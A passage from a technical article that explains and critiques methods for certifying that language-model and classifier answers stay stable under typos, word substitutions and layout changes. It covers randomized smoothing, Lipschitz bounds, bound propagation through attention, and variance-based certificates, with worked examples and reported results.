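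RoMA uses a statistical test to check whether the values follow a bell curve and, if necessary, rescales them to make them more symmetrical. Levy and colleagues tried it on two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which classified 1,821 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the values followed a bell curve for 81.6% of sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other. Even when the values pass the test, a sample of up to 1,000 provides little information about events that happen once in 11,000.

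With typos, the assumption failed altogether, and rescaling didn't help. For a sample of 500 sentences with 500 typos each, RoMA estimated average stability rates of 94.44% and 93.94%. Levy and colleagues then tested every possible one-letter replacement in all 1,821 sentences and found rates of 94.61% and 93.84%. The averages were close, but that doesn't show that the estimates for individual sentences were accurate.

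On six small networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the results from Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing all possible inputs into regions until it can prove each region safe or unsafe. Exact Count took between 4 and 62 minutes on these networks and RoMA took about 8, so RoMA was slower on the two easiest. On networks of about 300 neurons that help aircraft avoid collisions, Exact Count did not finish in 24 hours, while RoMA took at most 16 minutes.

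A one-point error can still lead to certifying a network that misses the target. For one of the six networks, the exact score was 89.40% but RoMA's estimate was 90.36%, which would have passed at a failure ratio of 10%. RoMA reports a best guess, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound is pessimistic by design, and the difference is greatest near the threshold. Nobody can repeat the comparison with exact scores on a large language model, because exact methods don't scale that far.

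RoMA's running time also depends on the type of perturbation. On one graphics processor, all 1,821 sentences took less than 36 minutes with word replacements and between 10 and 11 hours with typos. A model with billions of parameters would take much longer.

For single typos, an operator may be able to test every case instead of estimating. A message of 100 letters has 2,500 versions with one letter replaced by another, and the model can answer all of them. If the answer never changes, the operator has a worst-case certificate with no error level. But with two letters replaced, there are already about 3.1 million versions.

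### From a vote to a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing gives worst-case guarantees for sets of prompt changes that are too large to test one by one. It replaces the model with a smoothed version, which runs the original model on many noisy copies of the prompt and returns the answer with the most votes. Unlike the copies in direct sampling, these copies don't have to be examples of the changes that the certificate covers, so the noise can be destructive and unrealistic. It only has to make the copies of two similar prompts so alike that their votes must be similar too.

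The simplest kind of noise hides words. Suppose it hides each word with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, and somebody changes $d$ words of the prompt. With probability $\beta^d$ the noise hides all the changed words, and the copy is the same as it would have been without the change. Only the other copies can produce a different vote. If an answer had a share $p$ of the votes before the change, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show that afterwards

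$$\text{its vote share} \;\geq\; p - (1 - \beta^d) .$$

Suppose the noise hides 90% of the words in a customer's message, and 960 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "complaint" rather than "enquiry". The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the vote share is about 94.8%. If somebody changes five words, at least one of them remains visible in 41% of copies, so "complaint" still has at least 54% of the votes. With six changed words, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority, so the certified radius is five words.

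Chen and colleagues prove that, for any vote share, this formula's guarantee is exact for some model, so certifying a larger radius requires more information about the model. With a majority vote between two answers, the formula can't certify even one changed word unless the noise hides more than half the text. But a model that sees only five words of a 50-word message will often guess, and if its guesses are evenly split, no radius can be certified.

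A large radius can mean that the text has little effect on the model's output. Chen and colleagues smoothed a detector of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B prompted to label each request safe or unsafe. In one test, they left the first ten tokens of every request intact and applied noise to the rest. The average certified radius rose from 3.87 tokens when the noise hid 10% of the remaining tokens to 12.35 when it hid half. When it hid all of them, the radius was infinite because changing hidden tokens could not affect the detector's decision.

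### The vote replaces the deployed model

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the model that produces the votes. In the example above, the original model may answer "enquiry" when it sees the whole message, and a single typo may change its answer even though it would not change the vote. An operator who runs the vote once to obtain a certificate, then sends customers the original model's answers, has no guarantee about those answers.

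To benefit from smoothing, the operator has to deploy the vote, which requires extra runs. Smoothing leaves the weights unchanged, so it can still count as post-hoc and training-free. But customers get a different system, whose accuracy depends on how well the original model handles damaged text. Chen and colleagues note that smaller models often handle such text poorly because their training rarely included it.

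A common remedy is to repair each copy before the model answers. RanMASK, an early method for text, only hides words, while SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill the gaps. Wang and colleagues tested both methods with Vicuna, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On unperturbed film reviews, RanMASK was 84.2% accurate and SelfDenoise was 90.4% accurate. The difference was smaller on news articles, at 82.3% against 84.1%.

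Repairing a perturbed copy can also change its meaning. In an example from Chen and colleagues, noise and repair changed a request for instructions on how to "hack into" a corporate network to one on how to "log into" it. They present this as a way of making harmful requests harmless, but for a classifier it means that some of the votes are based on text with a different meaning from the original prompt.

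Wang and colleagues' own method, CluCERT, fills the gaps with synonyms. It then groups the copies by similarity of meaning, and only the largest group votes. With 1,000 copies per text and ChatGPT-3.5 as the model, CluCERT had the largest average radius on each of three tasks, measured in words:

| | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| News articles | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
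| Mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Choosing synonyms without a language model also makes CluCERT about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise. This reduces the computation per copy, but the model being certified still has to answer many copies.

The proof behind the larger radii has several gaps. It treats two copies as identical whenever the noise hides all the changed words. This is true only if the replacements depend on the visible words alone, but a dictionary synonym depends on the hidden word. If somebody changes "good" to "awful" and the noise hides that word, the replacement might be "fine" for the original and "dreadful" for the altered text.

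The proof also multiplies the possible shift in votes by a factor between 0 and 1, which represents how often the answer differs when a changed word stays visible. Only a factor of 1 is safe without further assumptions. Wang and colleagues instead use the answer's own vote share, assuming that a copy's answer is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible in it. With two answers and a vote share of 70%, this raises the largest shift the certificate allows from 20 percentage points to 29.

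Counting votes only in the largest group of copies can raise the vote share. Suppose 800 of 1,000 copies are in the largest group, and 760 of those are classified as positive. The vote share is then 95%. If the other 200 copies are evenly split, the share among all copies is only 86%. The smoothing formula was derived for a vote that includes every copy, so it seems safer to read CluCERT's radii as estimates of stability than as proved guarantees.

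### Deleting words to cover insertions

Certificates based on hiding words cover replacements but not inserted or missing words, because each hidden word leaves a gap in its place. Noise that deletes words leaves no gap. For example, deleting "very" from "the film was very good" gives "the film was good", so the two sentences can produce the same noisy copies. A certificate based on deletion therefore covers every text within a given edit distance, counted here in tokens.

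Existing deletion methods, such as CERT-ED, delete the same proportion of every text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete more from longer ones, which can usually lose more words before the answer changes. For a text of $|x|$ tokens, the deletion rate is

$$\max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right),$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest rate allowed and $k$ is roughly the number of tokens that survive in a long text. With $p_{\min} = 0.9$ and $k = 20$, a 100-token message keeps about 10 tokens and a 1,000-token message about 20. This complicates the proof, because inserting one word also changes the deletion rate for all the others. Huang and colleagues account for this by checking every combination of edits at each radius.

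The procedure needs no labels. It uses 1,000 perturbed copies of the prompt to choose the most common answer and another 4,000 to certify it. The samples are separate because reusing the first would inflate the vote share of an answer that happened to do well in it. If the two samples have different top answers, the certified radius is zero.

Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel and a version with tuned deletion rates on business reviews, film reviews, emails and news articles. Accuracy was at most 2% lower than with CERT-ED and RanMASK, while the average certified radius was more than 50% larger. The median number of texts covered by a certificate was up to 30 orders of magnitude higher.

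An increase of thirty orders of magnitude in the number of covered texts corresponds to only four or five more edits. A 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about ten million possible one-token replacements, so each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly $10^7$. The increase is still useful for long emails, where somebody may well make several changes. However, the experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 model far smaller than current language models, and a training procedure for the smoothed classifiers. An operator who is unable to retrain a model can't assume the same accuracy on texts with most of their words missing.

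### A million copies per prompt

Chen and colleagues used much larger samples to certify their detectors of harmful requests, running one million noisy copies of each of 50 requests. With noise that replaced 10% of tokens at random, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. This is close to the useful limit for such short requests, since they estimated that an average of only 2.12 tokens could change before the harmful meaning might disappear. Longer text leaves more room for improvement. When they repeated each request five times, that limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.84.

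Their detectors flag a request if at least 0.0046% of the noisy copies (46 in a million) are labelled unsafe, rather than taking a majority vote. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts, and they caution that these tests do not establish the false alarm rate on other traffic.

The low threshold explains both the radius and the sample size. When the noise hides 10% of tokens, it hides a single changed token in 10% of copies, both of two in 1%, all of three in 0.1% and all of four in 0.01%. So to certify four changed tokens, the operator must show that more than 99.99% of copies of the original request are labelled unsafe. Even if all 10,000 sampled copies are labelled unsafe, the operator can conclude with 99% confidence only that the true rate is at least 99.95%. Across three detectors with this kind of noise, cutting the sample from a million to 10,000 reduced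 the average radius from 1.64 to 1.39.

A help desk that sorts messages by majority vote needs a threshold of 50%. The average radius was zero at that threshold, and even at 10%, because a changed token stays visible in 90% of copies. More noise could make a positive radius possible, but only if the model can still recognise a complaint from the few words that remain. Voting is also harder with longer answers, because generated texts rarely match word for word.

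The 99% confidence applies to each request separately. With independent samples, the chance that at least one of the 50 bounds is wrong can be as high as 39%. Lowering the error level for each prompt to 0.02% would reduce that chance to 1%.

Each combination of detector and noise required 50 million detector runs, plus the runs of the model that repaired the copies. The full set of experiments took Chen and colleagues about two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 processors.

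## Certifying a prompt from a single forward pass

Voting takes thousands of runs because it uses only the model's answers. An operator who can read the weights can use them to bound how far the logits move when the input changes. With that bound, a single run can support a worst-case certificate that needs no labels and has no error level. The operator can get the bound by calculating a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, or by tracking the range of possible values layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. Both methods work on small networks, but on a large language model their bounds are usually too loose to certify anything.

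### From a margin to a radius

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. If $x$ stands for the embeddings of a prompt and $z(x)$ for the logits, then for any other embeddings $x'$

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert \;\leq\; L \, \lVert x' - x \rVert .$$

For a given movement of the logits, the top answer's lead shrinks fastest if its logit falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount $t$. The logits have then moved a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,t$ and the lead has shrunk by $2t$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as much. So if the embeddings move by $r$, the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,r$, and the answer stays the same as long as

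$$r \;<\; \frac{\text{predicted-label margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

In the question about plants, the model's margin in the first layout was 0.8. If $L = 1$, the certified radius is 0.57, which covers the replacement of "good" with "great" at distance 0.5 in the earlier example. If $L = 2$, the radius is 0.28 and covers no replacement.

A large margin means little unless the constant $L$ is known. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten, so the radius doesn't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such certificates, gives an example from image recognition. A standard network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on one picture, but a change of about 0.07 in the pixels was enough to eliminate it. A network designed to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

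### Multiplying over 64 blocks

The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector. For a chain of layers, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole chain, and it takes little computation.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are not simple chains, because each block adds its output to its input. If the block's own output has constant $c$, the sum has a constant of at most $1 + c$, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with two blocks each, one for attention and one feed-forward, which makes 64 factors. With invented values of $c$, and ignoring the final layer that produces the logits, a margin of 0.8 gives these radii:

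| Constant $c$ of each block | Bound for 64 blocks | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 0.1 | 446 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.30 |

Only the last radius is anywhere near the distance between two words, and it requires blocks that hardly respond to their input.

The product is usually far larger than the network's true constant, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Finding the true constant of a large network is much harder than multiplying the layers' constants.

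An error in computing the constant can make the certified radius needlessly small or, more dangerously, too large. The power method, a common algorithm, approaches a matrix's largest stretch factor from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius within which attacks succeeded.

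### Why attention has no constant

Even the pessimistic product is unavailable for attention. An attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. To update a token, it multiplies the token's query by every key to get scores. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The input therefore affects both the values and the weights.

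Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no fixed number limits how far the output can move relative to the input. For example, suppose three tokens are single numbers, 0, $c$ and $-c$, and each token's query, key and value all equal its number. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three values, which is also zero. If the first token moves slightly above zero, its score for $c$ rises and its score for $-c$ falls, so its output shifts towards $c$. For small movements, the output moves $(2c^2+1)/3$ times as far as the token. This ratio is 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$, and it grows without limit as $c$ increases.

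Real prompts can't contain arbitrarily large vectors, because the vocabulary is finite and most models rescale the vectors before each attention block. A Lipschitz constant can therefore exist for a limited region around a prompt. But rescaling a vector from length 0.01 to length 1 also magnifies small changes perpendicular to it by a factor of 100.

Several researchers have derived local bounds for attention. An early one grows with the square of the number of tokens, and one by Castin and colleagues from 2024 grows only with its square root. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, also take account of how a prompt's attention is distributed. For one attention head, their bound is

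$$\lVert W_V \rVert \left( \lVert P \rVert + 2\, \lVert X \rVert^2 \, \lVert A \rVert \, \max_i \lVert M_i \rVert \right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. $W_V$ contains the weights that produce the values, $A$ combines those for queries and keys, $X$ contains the token vectors and $P$ the attention weights. $M_i$ describes how strongly token $i$'s attention weights respond to changes in its scores. Its norm is at most ½, which it reaches when two tokens share all the attention equally, and it approaches zero when one token gets nearly all of it.

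For 100 tokens with vectors of length 1, and with $\lVert W_V \rVert = \lVert A \rVert = 1$, the bound from 2024 is about 39. The newer bound is at most 3 if every token spreads its attention evenly and at most 14 if every token gives 99% of its attention to one other token, but it can reach 110 if a token divides its attention equally between two others. The newer bound still seems to be better in practice. Yudin and colleagues found it considerably tighter than earlier bounds across the layers of ViT-L, an image model that divides each picture into 196 tokens.

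Computing this bound requires the weights, the token vectors and the attention weights, all of which are available during a normal run. But the result applies only to the exact prompt that the model processed. A certificate needs the largest value anywhere within the certified radius, and attention weights may change considerably over that distance. The operator therefore has to choose a radius, bound the constant throughout it, and check whether the margin is large enough. The factors from each layer also still multiply, so a bound of 3 for each attention block gives $4^{32}$, or $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, over 32 layers, even without the feed-forward blocks.

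Some researchers have replaced the dot product in attention with a function that does have a constant, but this requires training a different model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters over the input.

### LipsLev certifies edits in one pass

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a convolutional network to certify text. Its method, LipsLev, takes a single forward pass and returns a radius in character edits, which can be insertions, deletions or replacements.

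The network turns each character into a vector of 150 numbers. A convolutional layer applies 100 filters to every window of 5 or 10 characters, and the network adds up the results over the whole text. A final linear layer converts the totals into a score for each answer.

To connect this with edit distance, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure the distance between two sequences of vectors by the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing it costs the distance between the old vector and the new one. A single edit to the text therefore costs at most $M(E)$, the larger of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between any two. The convolution multiplies this by at most $M(K)$, which is a sum over the positions in a window, because one character appears in several windows. For the top answer $a$ and a rival $j$, with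 final-layer weights $w_a$ and $w_j$, each edit can then reduce the lead by at most

$$G_{a,j} = \lVert w_a - w_j \rVert \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E).$$

The certified radius is the lead over a rival divided by $G_{a,j}$, rounded down, using the rival that gives the smallest result. If the lead over that rival is 2.7 and $G_{a,j}$ is 1, the model's answer survives any two edits.

The network needs special training, in which Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by the layer's constant so that the whole network has a constant of at most 1. They report the share of texts that the model both gets right and certifies. For each data set, this table shows the version with the most texts certified at one edit:

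| | Accuracy | Right after every single edit | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Film reviews, short | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Film reviews, long | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The second column comes from testing every text one edit away from the original, which took 29 seconds per news item. LipsLev took 0.01 seconds. Fake-news articles took over 16 minutes each to test, so the last row covers only 50 of them. The same type of model certified 4% of 1,000 articles even at ten edits. Longer texts are easier to certify, probably because each character matters less.

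The training reduces accuracy. On short film reviews, the same small network was right 86–89% of the time with ordinary training and 63–67% with the special training. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. LipsLev certified 7–11% of the network's answers after the special training, but none after ordinary training. With ordinary training, the constants ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured distance, so certifying one edit would require a lead of at least 129.

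A gentler approach trains the model normally but adds a penalty for large constants. When the penalty was weak, LipsLev still certified almost nothing. With the strongest penalty, it certified up to 55.7% of the reviews, but accuracy fell to 56–58% because the model hardly used the text.

LipsLev can't yet be extended to language models. Adding a second, third or fourth convolutional layer lowered both accuracy and the share of inputs certified, and attention has no Lipschitz constant to put in the formula. Swapping two letters in a word may also split one token into several, and nobody has a useful bound on how far such an edit can move the embeddings. Language models are also much larger. The convolution in LipsLev has at most 150,000 weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 50,000 times as many.

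Another way to avoid both labels and repeated runs is to train a model to imitate the result of voting. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging any model's output over Gaussian noise, followed by a simple rescaling, gives a function with a known Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (Campbell, Finlay and Oberman, 2020) retrained an image classifier to produce such an average in one run, using no labels and only one epoch (one pass through the training data). That is little training for an image classifier, but it changes the weights, so the method doesn't meet the requirement to avoid retraining.

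### Carrying ranges through an attention block

Bound propagation starts with the range of inputs allowed around one prompt and computes a range for each later quantity in the model, so it doesn't need a constant that holds for all inputs. The prompt is certified if the model's top answer still has the highest logit in every case the final ranges allow.

In a small attention block, suppose two tokens are the numbers $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, each free to move by 0.2, and that every query, key and value equals the token's number. The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. For the first token, it gives:

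| | Without perturbation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score for itself, $x_1 \cdot x_1$ | 1 | 0.64 to 1.44 |
| Score for the other token, $x_1 \cdot x_2$ | 0 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Weight on itself | 73% | 60% to 84% |
| Weight on the other token | 27% | 16% to 40% |
| Output | 0.73 | 0.40 to 1.09 |

The true range of the output is only 0.49 to 0.98. The interval is sound because it contains every possible output, but it is 41% too wide.

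The extra width comes from combinations that can't occur. The bound of 1.09 uses weights of 84% and 40%, which add up to 124%. The bound of 0.40 uses $x_2 = 0.2$ for the weights and $x_2 = -0.2$ for the values. The method allows these combinations because an interval doesn't record which input produced which value.

The next layer starts from the widened ranges and adds more impossible combinations. If each of 32 layers made the ranges 41% too wide, the final ranges would be about 65,000 times too wide.

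Linear bounds reduce the problem by keeping some of the connections between quantities. They bound each quantity above and below by linear functions of the inputs rather than by two fixed numbers, so changes in quantities that depend on the same token can partly cancel. The product of a query and a key is difficult to bound this way because it is not linear in its two factors.

If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0. It is also at least $q + k - 1$, because $(1-q)(1-k)$ can't be negative. The first bound is closer to the true product of 0.01 when both numbers are 0.1 (0 against −0.8), while the second is closer to the true product of 0.81 when both are 0.9 (0.8 against 0). Earlier work on transformers used the same one of these bounds for every product. Keeping both for every product would be more accurate, but the number of cases would grow exponentially.

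*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two bounds using ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$ equals $a + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$. Researchers have spent years finding good linear bounds for ReLU because so many networks contain it, and Liu and colleagues can reuse that work. One version of their method picks a bound by a simple rule. The other searches for the best combination and stops as soon as it can certify the prompt.

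They tested both on ten models that classify the sentiment of sentences, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the 110-million-parameter BERT, with 140 tasks per model. Their bounds were tighter than those of the leading earlier method on most tasks, but took longer to compute. The perturbations lie within balls around the embeddings of selected words, so a larger certified radius doesn't necessarily cover more actual sentences.

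### An exact answer for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves a later step, which turns the scores into weights. Earlier methods first approximate the softmax function, then work out how the weights affect the output. *Vertex-Softmax* computes the lowest possible weighted average directly from the score intervals and fixed lower bounds for the values.

The lowest average always occurs with each score at either the top or the bottom of its interval. For 49 tokens, that leaves $2^{49}$ combinations, or more than 500 trillion. But the average is lowest when the tokens with the smallest values get as much weight as possible and the rest get as little as possible. After sorting the tokens by value, we only need to find the dividing point between the two groups, so checking 50 combinations is enough.

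In the two-token example, this lowers the top of the output range from 1.09 to 1.04, because the weights must now add up to 100%. The bottom stays at 0.40, because the method still doesn't account for $x_2$ affecting both the weights and the values. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better using only the score intervals and fixed values, so any further improvement has to preserve information that those intervals discard.

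They tested the method on small attention models that recognise handwritten digits. Each model divides a picture into 16 or 49 tokens, and every pixel may change by up to a stated amount. The comparison is with CROWN, a standard method based on linear bounds, and the percentages are shares of correctly classified pictures:

| Task | Maximum pixel change | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
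| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In selected tests, the exact calculation took 0.03–0.07 seconds per case, compared with 268–395 seconds for a method that repeatedly divides the input range into smaller parts.

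The gains are smaller on harder tasks. With ten possible answers instead of two, most pictures remain uncertified. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added a feed-forward block after the attention and tested pictures of clothing, the certified share of all pictures rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at a pixel change of 0.02. In a separate test on artificial data, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. A help-desk message can easily exceed 32 tokens, and a deployed model passes it through dozens of layers.

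### Ranges of text

Pixels vary continuously, so an interval of pixel values naturally describes small changes to a picture. Intervals work less well for text. If any one character in a message may change, the interval at every position must contain the vectors of all possible characters. Together, these intervals allow every text of the same length, including messages with the opposite meaning, and no useful model would give them all the same answer.

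A table of synonyms avoids this by limiting the choices at each position. Another solution is to run the first layers on every edited version separately and form the intervals afterwards. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried this second approach on their news classifier, where a text could have up to 85,686 versions at distance one. It took slightly longer than running the whole network on every version and certified fewer texts.

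Bound propagation avoids extra inference passes only in a narrow sense. The model answers the prompt once, but the operator must also compute a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, which takes at least as much work as another run. Linear bounds take even more work. By comparison, a Lipschitz certificate needs only a division once the Lipschitz constant is known.

### Whether to certify a model that was not trained for it

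Brau and colleagues write that the Lipschitz formula is "of little practical use" on its own. A better estimate of the constant wouldn't necessarily help, because ordinary training isn't designed to keep prompts away from the points where the answer changes. They conclude that a network needs both a known constant and training for large margins. The results for film reviews support this conclusion, since the normally trained network was by far the most accurate but had no certified answers.

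But a failed proof doesn't show that a prompt is fragile. On news topics, LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the texts that its model classified correctly under every possible single edit, even though the model had been trained specifically for this proof. For the normally trained network, nobody reported how many answers stayed correct under every edit, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to its full accuracy.

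Better proofs can recover some of these cases without changing the model. In one digit test, the exact softmax calculation nearly quadrupled the certified share with the same weights. That gain and the loss of more than 20 points of accuracy that certified training caused on film reviews are the best arguments for continuing to work on finished models. An operator who can't retrain can get a deterministic certificate only from such proofs or by testing every permitted change.

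But neither approach is much use to an operator yet. The transformers in these experiments are tiny compared with deployed models, and there is no evidence that the proofs would still work with dozens more layers and hundreds more tokens. Lipschitz constants are more promising for a small part of a network, such as the final layer, where there is no long product to compute. Combining that layer's constant with measurements of how far perturbations move its input features can then give a probabilistic bound.

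## Certifying a prompt from measured perturbation statistics

Bounds calculated from the weights of a large network are too loose to certify much, but an operator can also perturb some prompts, run the model and measure how much its internal values change. Zhou and colleagues build their theory on the mean and variance of these changes. They use them to derive certificates for single features and logits, which need no labels, and a certificate for the margin, which in their version needs labels.

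### Perturbation-induced bias

Let $M(x)$ be one number that the network computes from a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates. It can be an internal feature or a logit, and $x$ can be the prompt's embeddings or the output of any earlier layer. A perturbation adds a random vector $\delta x$ and causes the shift

$$f(x, \delta x) = M(x + \delta x) - M(x).$$

The perturbation-induced bias at $x$ is the average of this shift over random perturbations, $\mathbb{E}[f(x, \delta x)]$.

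Random perturbations can shift a network's average output because the network isn't linear, and the size of this bias depends on the prompt. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 0 and perturbations move it to −1 or 1 equally often. The output is then 0 or 1 equally often, so it averages 0.5 instead of the original 0. If the input is 5, the same perturbations give outputs of 4 or 6, which average 5, so the bias is zero.

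The effects of real edits may not cancel out even before they reach a ReLU. For example, wrapping text in markup always adds tokens, so it may push a feature in the same direction every time. Zhou and colleagues measured the 4,096 features that feed the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that layout changes probably bias many of them.

A steady shift in the logits can do as much harm as an erratic one. If perturbations lower the top answer's logit by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and leave the other logits unchanged, nearly every perturbation will change an answer that leads by 0.4. Reducing the variance further would not prevent this.

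### Two certificates for a feature

Both certificates cover a list of $m$ prompts. Let $C$ be the feature's largest absolute bias on any of them. Each certificate gives a tolerance $\epsilon$ such that, with probability at least $1-\phi$, the feature shifts by no more than $\epsilon$ on all $m$ prompts. Zhou and colleagues call $\epsilon$ a robustness radius, but unlike the radius in other certificates, it is better when smaller.

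The first certificate, their Theorem B.1, assumes that the coordinates of $\delta x$ are independent, that each lies between $-c$ and $c$, and that $M$ has a Lipschitz constant $\gamma$. Redrawing one coordinate moves it by at most $2c$, so it changes the shift by at most $2c\gamma$. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent quantities that each have a limited effect on the result. Here it gives

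$$\Pr\big(|f - \mathbb{E}[f]| \geq \xi\big) \;\leq\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{\xi^2}{2n c^2\gamma^2}\right).$$

The probability that the shift strays this far on at least one of the $m$ prompts is at most $m$ times as large. Setting that product equal to $\phi$, solving for $\xi$ and adding the largest bias gives the tolerance

$$\epsilon = C + c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\phi}} .$$

Theorem B.5 needs neither independence nor a Lipschitz constant. It uses an upper bound $V$ on the variance of the shift for every prompt on the list. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of straying by $\xi$ to $V/\xi^2$ for each prompt, so the tolerance is

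$$\epsilon = C + \sqrt{\frac{mV}{\phi}} .$$

With 4,096 coordinates, 70 prompts and $\phi = 0.05$, the first tolerance is $C + 255c\gamma$ and the second is $C$ plus 37 standard deviations.

The first of these is worse than a bound that uses no probability. If no coordinate moves by more than $c$, the whole vector moves by at most $c\sqrt{4096} = 64c$, so the feature shifts by at most $64c\gamma$. This holds for every perturbation and requires neither independence nor a measured bias. Zhou and colleagues don't make this comparison, but the bound without probability is tighter for any number of coordinates $n$. The square root in their formula exceeds $\sqrt{n}$ whenever $2\ln(2m/\phi)$ is greater than 1, which is true for any list of prompts and any failure ratio below 100%.

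The bound is so loose because the proof assumes every coordinate can have the full effect $\gamma$, even though the Lipschitz constant limits their combined effect. For a linear feature with weights $w$, coordinate $j$ has an effect of only $|w_j|$, and the squares of these effects add up to $\gamma^2$. Using these smaller effects removes the factor $n$ and lowers the tolerance to $C + 4.0c\gamma$. That would be useful for the final layer if the coordinates were independent, but a single typo is likely to change thousands of them together.

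The second certificate is more practical because an operator can measure a variance. It requires 37 standard deviations because it covers all 70 prompts at once. A help desk answers each message separately, so it can certify one prompt at a time, which requires only 4.5 standard deviations at the same failure ratio.

### From score shifts to a stable answer

To certify an answer, the operator applies these bounds to the logits of the permitted answers. As before, the answer stays the same if the predicted-label margin is more than twice the largest shift, which here is $2\epsilon$.

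Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, also prove that an image classifier's top answer can't change if every probability moves by less than half the gap between the top two. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, apply this step to the correct answer's margin in a proof about small changes to a model's weights.

In the question about plants, the margin in the first layout was 0.8, so the tolerance must be below 0.4. Suppose the average shift of each of the four logits is at most 0.05 in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.05. To keep the total failure ratio at 0.1, the operator can allow each logit a failure ratio of 0.025. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a tolerance of $0.05 + 0.05\sqrt{40} \approx 0.37$, which is below 0.4, so the operator can certify the prompt.

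Bounding each logit separately can require a larger margin than necessary, because logits may move together. If a new layout raises all four logits by 1, the answer stays the same, but allowing each logit to shift by 1 requires a margin above 2. Measuring how much the lead changes avoids this.

The more serious limitation is that the certificate covers only the prompts on the list. $C$ and $V$ are upper bounds for those $m$ prompts, and Zhou and colleagues avoid assuming that the list is a random sample. Even if the average shift is at most 0.05 on 70 complaints about deliveries, it may be 2 on the next message, which contains a table of prices. To add that message to the list, the operator has to bound the message's mean and variance, which in practice means running perturbed copies of it.

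### A certificate for the margin

Theorem F.1 works with the lead directly. It measures the lead as a distance in the space of features that enter the final layer. If $x$ now stands for those features, $z_j(x)$ for the logit of answer $j$ and $w_j$ for the final layer's weights for that answer, the geometric margin of the correct answer $y$ is

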